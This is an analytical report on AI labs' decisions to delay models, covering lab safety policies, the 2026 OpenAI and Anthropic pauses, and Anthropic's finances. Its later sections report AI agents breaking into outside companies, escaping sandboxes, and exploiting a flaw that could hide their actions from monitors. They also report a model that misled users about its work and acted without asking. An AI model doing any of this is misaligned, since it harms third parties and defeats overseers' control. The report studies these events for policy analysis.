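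But AISI also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the first simulated attack in six out of ten attempts. It completed a second, Cooling Tower, in three out of ten, which no other model had ever done. Two models can both pass a test while one is still well ahead. Both simulations were fairly easy compared with a real attack, because the networks had no active defences and the attacker started with access to them.

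Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives a better measure of the gap. The research group, which tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests of hacking ability. Most of them measured how well a model can write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a known flaw. An early version of Mythos Preview was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better, at about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, compared with about three months for GPT-5.5.

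These figures roughly support Amodei's claim that Anthropic used "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". On 7 April, Mythos Preview was at the level the trend would reach seven months later, in early November. A rival that stayed three months ahead of the trend would reach that level in early August. Anthropic's lead in April was therefore about four months, and by 9 June it had used just over two of them.

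The estimate is very uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% intervals run from 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and from 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5, so the real lead could have been anywhere from zero to about a year. The estimate also applies mainly to writing exploits. Epoch AI couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws, because Project Glasswing paid for far more searching than anyone had done before. In curl, a widely used program that experts had already checked many times, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

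Mythos Preview was also a large jump in general ability. A forum post, *Over eight months of progress in two*, estimates that it was more than eight months of normal progress ahead of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. The estimate compares two Anthropic models, so it doesn't measure Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. Part of the jump came from Mythos being a larger model than Opus. Zvi points out in *Claude Mythos #3* that a larger model should be above the trend. A rival with enough chips can build a larger model too, so a lead that comes from size may not last.

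"Sacrificed" also needs some qualification. Unlike the six-week delay of pretraining in November, the hold on Mythos left Anthropic free to use its best model for research, and it kept most competitors from distilling that model. Anthropic lost about two months in which it could have sold the public a model that nobody else could match. It still had some of its lead in June, when, by its own account, Fable 5 beat the models of OpenAI and Google DeepMind on every benchmark.

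The lead had shrunk further by the autumn. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October, six months after announcing Mythos Preview, that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploits.

### Was the model too expensive to sell?

Amodei's post doesn't mention a commercial reason for waiting. In drafts that leaked in March, Anthropic described the model as "very expensive for us to serve" and planned to make it "much more efficient before any general release", The Decoder reports. AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Participants in Project Glasswing paid $25 for a million tokens of input and $125 for a million tokens of output once their free use ran out. Fable 5 cost 60% less, at $10 and $50, according to *Behold Mythos!*. That was still twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models.

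If Anthropic didn't have enough chips to serve everyone in April, it could not have released the model to everyone anyway, so the delay cost it less than Amodei suggests. It would have lost only the income from selling the model at a high price to the few customers willing to pay.

Cost explains the price cut better than it explains who got access. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so they probably cost about the same to run. If cost had been the only obstacle, Anthropic could have sold both to the public in June, but it held back Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. It also accepted that Fable 5 would refuse some legitimate scientific and security work, making it less useful to customers in those fields.

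Before the June release, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that general access would need "highly robust safeguards", which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. Soon afterwards, Anthropic decided that it had met this demanding condition. The decision may have been correct, but the company was judging its own work while it had a product to sell. According to Tech Trenches, it had also confidentially filed for a stock-market listing at the start of June, about a week before the launch.

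The timing made some people suspicious of the whole episode. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the analyst Ben Thompson has some sympathy for those who call Anthropic's warnings marketing, since the company went from "too dangerous" to a public release in two months. A security expert says in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* that organisations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity". These are better reasons to distrust how Anthropic described the model than to think it invented the danger, because Epoch AI found a real improvement in writing exploits. Publicity also doesn't easily explain why Anthropic went nine weeks without general sales, since it could have issued the same warnings and sold the model a few weeks later.

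### Comparing the four delays

The table compares how long each lab waited with how long its rivals needed to catch up.

| Model | Time held back | Time until a rival had a similar model | Who paid for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Almost 9 months | About 6 months | Donors, then Microsoft |
| First Claude | About 6 months | None, since OpenAI probably had a better one | Investors |
| GPT-4 | About 7 months | About 18 months | Mostly Microsoft |
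| Mythos Preview | 9 to 15 weeks | About 4 months from April, for writing exploits | Investors and customers |

Profits did not pay for any of the first three delays. Anthropic's delay of the first Claude is the best evidence that a lab can wait without profits, because the company had a product it could have sold and almost no other income. But investors had given it enough cash to cover the six-month delay. None of these labs was close to running out of money, so the cases can't show whether a lab with no financial slack could wait.

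A lead does not seem strictly necessary for a delay either. OpenAI held back GPT-2 after others had copied it, and Anthropic held back Claude after ChatGPT came out. The labs seemed to have the least to lose in these two cases, since OpenAI wasn't selling anything and Anthropic couldn't yet know how valuable a chatbot would be. When they had more at stake, with GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, they released the model while they were probably still ahead. This fits the weaker claim that a lead makes it easier to wait.

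Leads also seem to have become shorter. OpenAI could take seven months to release GPT-4 and still stay ahead for another year. A seven-month delay from April 2026 would probably have used up Anthropic's four-month lead in writing exploits, although that figure covers only that one skill.

The people in charge may matter as much as the lead. Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2, according to Tech Trenches, and he ran Anthropic during both of its delays, so he was involved in three of the four cases. People also remember these cases because a lab waited, so they don't show how often a lab with a lead releases its model without waiting. OpenAI did that with ChatGPT in November 2022, when it already had an unreleased GPT-4.

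## What do the labs' own policies say about waiting when rivals are close?

Anthropic's safety policy didn't require the company to hold back Mythos Preview, but it does commit the company to a delay in some other situations. Other leading labs have made similar promises. Most of these promises depend in some way on what rivals do, and one of Anthropic's depends directly on having a lead. None of the clauses compared here mentions how much money a lab has.

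### From a pledge to a condition

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, contained a promise that did not depend on what rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, describes the promise as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. If those measures weren't ready, Anthropic would have to wait, even if a rival overtook it.

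Even then, Anthropic could always revise the policy, as Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the later rewrite, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The company had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause even if its rivals didn't, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

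In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the pledge with narrower commitments in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). These cover "highly capable" models, defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

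Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' precautions, delaying if necessary, when it has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models can make strong safety arguments. If a single competitor adopts a much better precaution, Anthropic will make a serious effort to copy it if it can do so at a similar cost, but won't necessarily delay.

These promises don't cover the situation that worries people most, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic then has no clear lead and can't show that all its competitors are careful, so even one careless company is enough to remove the duty to delay. Uncertainty can also remove it, because the duty depends on clear or strong evidence about models that rivals may be keeping in-house.

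Even a leader may not have to finish its safety work. Suppose Anthropic is five months ahead, needs eight months to make a model safe, and considers any lead of more than two months significant. If it stops development and its rivals don't, after three months its lead will have shrunk to two. The promise then expires with five months of safety work left. Anthropic doesn't define "significant", so the real cutoff could be more or less than two months. This clause covers the lead, *L*, but not the spare cash, *S*, in the formula for the longest possible delay.

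The clause also differs from the common argument that a lab must be ahead before it can wait. It makes a lead sufficient for a delay, provided that the model is highly capable and not yet safe enough, but not necessary. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. When Anthropic (2026) first clarified this point in April, it explained that it had always been free to pause in such cases, though that freedom commits the company to much less than a requirement to pause would.

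Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a model may go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' systems are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. The trust elects a majority of the company's directors, but according to Zvi, the founders can overrule it if the employees support them.

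### Why Anthropic gave up the pledge

Anthropic described the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

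Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder who was then its Responsible Scaling Officer, said in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* that the company had hoped its early promises would lead to a treaty or legislation, but that hadn't happened. He also thought that if Anthropic stopped training frontier models while others continued, nobody would take its warnings seriously.

Another reason is unrelated to rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky said the old commitments had created pressure to understate what models could do, while adding little safety.

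Critics accept some of this reasoning but object to the broken promise. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer agrees that Anthropic wouldn't make the world much safer by withholding a model if OpenAI released an equally dangerous one. But Anthropic wrote that it "cannot" commit to certain safeguards alone, and he thinks "will not" would be more accurate. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi credits the company with announcing the change before it broke the pledge in practice. But he thinks people had relied on the pledge, and that abandoning it makes labs and governments less likely to trust future promises.

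That is a serious drawback, because a lab has more reason to wait if it believes its rivals will wait too. But the promise was of little use for this purpose if Anthropic would have broken it under pressure. The critics' case is strongest if Anthropic would have kept its word, or if the pledge itself made a pause more likely by making it embarrassing to go ahead.

### Is Anthropic now covered by its own clause?

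The lead condition became less hypothetical in November 2026. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It did so in an amendment to its S-1, the prospectus a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public.

A company meets this threshold if it has a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they otherwise would, with automated research plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold,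 though it wasn't certain.

The lead clause covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so this forecast may bring the company close to meeting the first half of the condition. Anthropic hasn't specified which future models it means or when it expects them. The second half is harder, because it requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Later that month, Amodei described the leading American companies as often only a few months apart, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If Anthropic counts a few months as "soon", the clause probably doesn't oblige it to wait.

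The clause could also take effect too late. In the first version of the prospectus, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a sharp acceleration in its research until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. If a lab realizes only afterwards that it has a highly capable model, it may have used part of its lead for further development instead of safety.

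The announcement is also relevant to the argument about bad incentives, because Anthropic declared on the basis of forecasts that it had crossed an important threshold. It would have had more reason to avoid doing so if a pause automatically followed. But it made the declaration in a share prospectus, where misleading investors can lead to lawsuits, so the new policy may not be the reason for it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also thought the public version of Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration. That version gave it as "less than a factor of 2", while METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, according to Zinner. Even so, most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned toward the view that Anthropic hadn't yet crossed the threshold.

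### What Anthropic told investors

Amodei had called for AI companies to "pace the frontier", or slow the development of the most capable models. According to Zvi, Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it will not do this alone. It says it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but it considers the other measures useful only if the whole industry adopts them. Zvi also reports that Anthropic's main business plan is to use its models to build better ones, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

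A company has good reason to describe every serious threat in a prospectus, since investors may sue if it leaves one out. Zvi thinks Anthropic also played down its willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to look like a normal company. The filing is better evidence of what Anthropic wanted shareholders to expect than of what Anthropic would do.

Anthropic did slow down alone five weeks after the first filing, when Amodei announced the six-week delay of pretraining. He said no security incident had prompted it, and Mathur reports that Amodei considered six weeks substantial with rivals so close. Such a short delay doesn't contradict a refusal to slow down alone for long, but an outsider wouldn't have predicted it from the prospectus or the lead clause.

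### OpenAI's two promises

OpenAI made a more radical promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would work out the details in individual agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

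The promise in OpenAI's charter applies when OpenAI is behind. If the leader can trust the second team to stop competing and help, it no longer has to hurry to stay ahead of that team. The charter could therefore make a leading rival more careful even if the rival's lead and money don't grow.

The weakness of this commitment is that OpenAI decides whether a rival is both close to success and trustworthy. OpenAI may sincerely doubt the values of a company it has competed with for years, and the charter names no outsider to settle the question. The leader also gains little from the commitment if a less careful company is just behind OpenAI.

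OpenAI's more detailed promises are in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it "may adjust" these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Weaker requirements could allow an earlier release. OpenAI promises that before making such a change, it will confirm that the risks have changed, publicly admit the change, and check that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

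This clause depends on whether a rival has released a model, regardless of how close the rival is. If a developer a year behind OpenAI releases a model that has just become dangerous, OpenAI may reconsider its safeguards even though it has a long lead. But it can't reconsider them under this clause just because a rival is one week behind and has yet to release anything. The condition about overall risk should still limit what OpenAI can do, because a weaker model on the market doesn't make a much stronger one harmless.

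Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can approve or reject safety recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the document "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it is vague about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI also hadn't worked out what safeguards it would need at the highest level of danger, which it calls Critical. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document about new laws, still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of the company's approach.

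### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind included a broader condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It said that some precautions do much less good if only one company takes them, and that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar.

Rivals' models can affect Meta's decisions under its Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, even though the framework has no clause about matching rivals. Meta focuses on catastrophes that nobody could cause with existing tools, and asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" them. If a competitor has already released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta's model may no longer count as adding a new danger.

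| Policy | What triggers a delay | What rivals' conduct changes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | A dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Nothing directly, but Anthropic might revise the policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A highly capable model that isn't safe enough, if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all such rivals are careful | A close and careless rival removes the duty to delay | The same two, plus the board and trust if rivals' risks are central to the case |
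| OpenAI charter, 2018 | A careful rival close to success | OpenAI stops competing and helps | OpenAI, through individual agreements |
| OpenAI framework, 2025 | A dangerous model without sufficient safeguards | An unsafe release may lower the requirements | OpenAI's leaders, with oversight by a board committee |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A model with a critical capability and inadequate safeguards | Google's use of the framework may depend on others | Internal safety councils |
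| Meta, 2025 | A model that adds a new catastrophic danger | Existing models may make the danger no longer new | Senior managers |

### Honesty or an excuse?

On a generous reading, the labs use these clauses to admit what competition would force them to do anyway. Rivals and governments can plan better around a limited promise that a lab will keep than around an absolute one that it will drop in a crisis. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors could also support the kind of mutual restraint modelled in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

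The less generous reading is that each lab can use the others' behavior as an excuse. If one careless company releases a dangerous model, OpenAI may lower its requirements, and Anthropic is no longer bound to match its rivals, because that commitment applies only when all of them are careful. OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the careless company does little to limit the damage if that company has almost no safeguards.

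The second reading fits Anthropic's clauses better than OpenAI's. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards unless it can justify weakening them, while Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence that it has a clear lead or that its rivals are careful. Anthropic may therefore go ahead when it doesn't know. Its board and trust still have to approve any decision that relies on rivals' risks, and it has to publish an analysis of how those rivals compare. These rules make it harder to use rivals as an excuse, but everyone who applies them belongs to the company or its governing bodies.

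Zvi points out that Anthropic can also change the policy whenever it likes, so outsiders have to trust the company. So far it has both abandoned a pledge to wait and waited when no clause required it, so the policy's text is a poor guide to whether it will wait. Anthropic wrote that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. A lab that could release sooner by judging its rivals careless would then no longer make that judgement itself.

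## What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026?

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work more than once, although no court or regulator had ordered them to. The two companies were close rivals throughout, so the pauses are direct evidence on whether a lab needs a lead before it can wait. No pause stopped all of a company's work, and press reports often misstated which work had stopped.

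### OpenAI's August pause

In July, OpenAI's agents (AI programs that use tools to carry out long tasks) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

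OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored code execution in a more limited form, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company's largest planned run was still on hold while staff tested safeguards on smaller runs.

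OpenAI also paused because it had concluded on 7 August that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of such concerns. Anthropic had postponed the release of Mythos Preview in April for a similar reason, but had not postponed its training.

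Customers may hardly have noticed OpenAI's pause. The company continued its product work and other research, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and later acknowledged that the pause "did not halt all research". The pause was more noticeable to its researchers. Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's work on safety and alignment, said in August that "we are very far from everything running back to normal", Forkast reports.

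OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, though it still held back some smaller experiments. Six days later it began releasing Astra, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT customers, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes. The large run was for future versions of Astra, so pausing it didn't stop OpenAI from selling the first version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also mentions delays to parts of Astra's own development and release. Outsiders can't tell how long these delays lasted because they don't know the original schedule.

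OpenAI described the security work as a "great cost", and part of that cost continues because the company now has to monitor all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools for its more capable models, which it had not done before. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power those models use when they run, so $100 million of monitored work would need about $20 million more. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the affected work.

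### Eleven days in September

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time the company halted training of its most capable models and restricted their internal use, which would have slowed its research more directly.

During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research systems. The agents used unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's settings to move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and resumed both training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

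OpenAI did not announce that it had resumed until 23 October. For three weeks the public had reason to think the pause was still going on, though a rival that suspected OpenAI had quietly resumed would have been right. Such a delay makes it harder for labs to slow down together, because a rival that wanted to pause for as long as OpenAI did could not have known when to start again.

Outsiders also couldn't judge whether OpenAI had finished its security overhaul. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier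 AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### The end of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not. News reports called this a delay, a halt or a cancellation, and "cancellation" seems the most accurate for this version of the model. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that OpenAI gave no new date. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI plans to reuse the base model for later GPT-6 models after finding out what went wrong and training the next version to behave better.

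The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and was less likely to give up on a difficult task. But it sometimes misled users about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking, even using outside tools when that could be risky. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between respecting limits and continuing to work when a task gets hard.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* notes that OpenAI treated this decision as separate from the training pause. The decision was the only one of OpenAI's that removed a planned product altogether, and it came shortly before the company's annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products.

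OpenAI probably lost less than it seems. GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old and still on sale, so OpenAI gave up only the extra income from a somewhat better model. A model that misreports its own work is also a worse product, so a company that cared only about satisfying its customers might have cancelled it too. That makes the cancellation weaker evidence of caution than a decision to withhold a model that customers would have liked.

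### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Staff discovered the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs. That summer, Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments (the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning) for several weeks.

Anthropic went on releasing models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Three weeks later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the industry should "slow down enough" to get through a dangerous period safely, and described what Anthropic was doing about it. Anthropic had announced three separate measures, but Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, both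 presented the news as a pause in releasing one model.

| What Anthropic put off | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next flagship model | From November to January, at least six weeks | Smaller research and development |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | Sales of models already released |
| Use of a newly trained frontier model to make later ones more capable | 14 days after training | Safety research, once the new model is approved for internal use |

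The pretraining delay costs Anthropic no sales in the short run. Amodei said that Anthropic might extend it if he wasn't satisfied with the company's progress on safety and security by January. Anthropic had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, Mathur reports. It had also moved dozens of technical staff to work on safety and security indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior leaders of the teams that build its models. Moving those people could slow its next models for much longer than six weeks.

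The pause in general release affects income sooner. Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, weren't good enough for more capable models. It delayed some launches and gave no end date for the pause. Anthropic had released two models on 9 November, so the pause either began after that or applied only to more capable models. Amodei also mentioned an earlier delay, when Anthropic limited its employees' use of a frontier model while it improved its monitoring.

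The 14-day wait is an experiment. If Anthropic trained three frontier models in a year, its researchers would go without the newest one for a total of six weeks, but they could keep using the previous one. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before anyone uses a much more capable model to improve its successors. That is more than four times as long as Anthropic's own wait, which gives a rough idea of how much more waiting the company would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

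The public cannot verify that Anthropic meant to start pretraining in November. Large training runs often start late for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips, but there is no evidence that this one was delayed for such a reason. Moving more than 100 people would also be an expensive way to support a false story. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given "employee-like access" to evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, so they may be able to check.

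### What the other companies did

Google kept releasing models. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, a day before OpenAI resumed training, and at first restricted who could use it. Several more Gemini 4 releases followed from October. Google had also had an incident in May, when Gemini broke into three companies during a test. It disclosed this on 18 September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*.

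Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in mid-September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, so a company could slow down when it had a reason to. Meta had disclosed on 5 August that a Muse model broke into another company during outside testing. Meta was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, so its delay is some evidence against the idea that only leading labs delay releases.

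Zuckerberg's position is consistent, but it works best when a company sees the danger in its own model and expects to suffer for ignoring it. OpenAI argued that a company that acts on the danger puts itself at a disadvantage. In an essay published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". They also complained that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

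They proposed that every developer should have to show its safeguards are good enough before its models pass certain levels of ability. They suggested measuring ability with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, alongside other tests. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) summarizes the argument that common standards would let developers be careful without falling behind competitors.

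OpenAI also decided to publish its perplexity results over time, although they are commercially sensitive. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms find it harder to go slowly together when neither can see the other's unreleased models, so publishing such results could help. Publishing would help much less if only OpenAI did it, or if the results came out months late.

### Why Anthropic's shares rose

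After its announcement, Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened on 30 November, Nolan reports, and were later up by more than 10%, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The company was worth around $1.3 trillion at the time, Scripps News reports, so a 7% rise would have added about $90 billion, more than the $81 billion it had raised in its listing.

Some of the rise was probably a recovery rather than a response to the delay. The shares had fallen the week before, and the company had lost about a third of its value in the eleven days after its first-day peak of $2 trillion. Index funds may also have had to buy the newly listed shares that day, whatever their managers thought of Amodei's essay.

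Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, though some experts thought they were exaggerated. On the Monday, the company disclosed that unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm related to a type of encryption, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Some investors may have bought the shares because they thought Anthropic had a very strong model in reserve.

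The reaction suggests that shareholders will tolerate a six-week delay. Those who expect AI companies to earn large profits for many years have little reason to sell because of a few weeks' delay. They might react differently to a delay of a year, or to one during which a rival took Anthropic's customers. A higher share price makes it easier to raise money, but it doesn't itself give the company cash.

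### Why they paused

The incidents best explain OpenAI's two training pauses. Each pause began soon after an agent had got past the company's controls, and OpenAI spent much of the time repairing those controls. The incidents also exposed OpenAI itself to the consequences of carelessness. A developer can blame a criminal who misuses its model, but in these cases OpenAI's own agents had broken into other people's systems. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. In the formula for Google's choice in 2022, this exposure raises *q*, the chance that going ahead will damage the existing business.

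An incident alone isn't enough to make a lab pause, however, since Google had one and kept releasing models. One possible reason is that Google's incident was less alarming. Its model guessed a password in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two, while hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Google also had several months between its test and the disclosure to make repairs unnoticed.

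Incidents are a weaker explanation for Anthropic's pretraining delay, since Amodei said none had prompted it. Still, the company's security work suggests it may have learned from that summer's events.

Money poorly explains the timing of OpenAI's pauses, which followed break-ins rather than new investment. It better explains Anthropic's November announcement, which came just after the company had raised a record sum. But Anthropic had also paused some training in the summer, months before the listing. A company can also decide on a delay well before announcing it.

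The role of lead time is harder to assess. Both companies paused some training that summer, so at least one of them did so without a lead over the other. But the pauses were short. Amodei considered even six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are so close, The Business Times reports. If the gap were three months, a six-week pause would use up almost half of it, and OpenAI's 11 days in September about an eighth. Even a lab that is slightly behind can manage an 11-day delay. These cases show that a lab can pause briefly without being in front, but they don't show that it would pause for a year.

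Both labs also had a lead over Chinese developers, which Amodei puts at six to 12 months. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so he may care more about this gap than about the one between Anthropic and OpenAI. In the race models' terms, his enmity would be higher toward a Chinese developer than toward an American one. A lab with this preference could accept losing first place in the US as long as its lead over Chinese developers stayed wide.

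Outside pressure was growing too. Florida's attorney general, who had been suing OpenAI since June, asked a state court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue agents the week OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock-market debut, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company. Democrats had won the midterm elections in November, after a campaign in which many voters turned against AI, so new laws looked more likely.

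A lab can sometimes avoid a compulsory pause by pausing voluntarily, at little loss to itself. But much of this pressure came from the incidents, so the two explanations are hard to separate. OpenAI's first restrictions came immediately after the July break-in, before politicians had much time to react. Pressure better explains Anthropic's announcement, which came four months after it disclosed its own break-ins and shortly after the election and the protests.

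Anthropic may also have paused to influence others. Johnson thinks the company meant to nudge other labs into calling for a larger halt, and Amodei wrote that he wanted to show "by example that responsible practices are possible". A lab with this aim might wait even without a lead, if it expected its rivals to follow. It is too early to know whether Anthropic's rivals will. Its announcement probably didn't prompt OpenAI's proposal for common limits, which appeared hours after Amodei's essay but built on one that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published on 22 November.

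## Do the leading labs have the money to wait, and do cheap open models take it away?

OpenAI and Anthropic could evidently afford pauses of a few weeks. Whether they could afford a pause of several months depends on their cash, the bills that continue while they wait, and the income the delayed model would have earned. Cheap open-weight models would make waiting harder if they cut that income. Anthropic published detailed accounts when it prepared to list its shares, while most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's finances comes from leaks and press reports.

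### Anthropic's cash and profits

Anthropic's revenue grew from $4.6 billion in 2025 to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Its first prospectus, filed on 26 October, covered results up to the end of June. An amended version a week later added the third quarter, according to Rijo's (2026) *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The quarterly figures are unaudited, and the January to March figures below are calculated from the half-year totals.

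| 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | About −12% |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | +$974 million | 19% |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | −$567 million | 15% |

The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and the cost of matching employees' donations to charity. Press reports before the amended filing had put it at 11% for the third quarter. By this measure, Anthropic kept about $2.5 billion of its third-quarter revenue. It still reported an operating loss because it recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for the donations and rented $5 billion of extra computing power at short notice and high prices.

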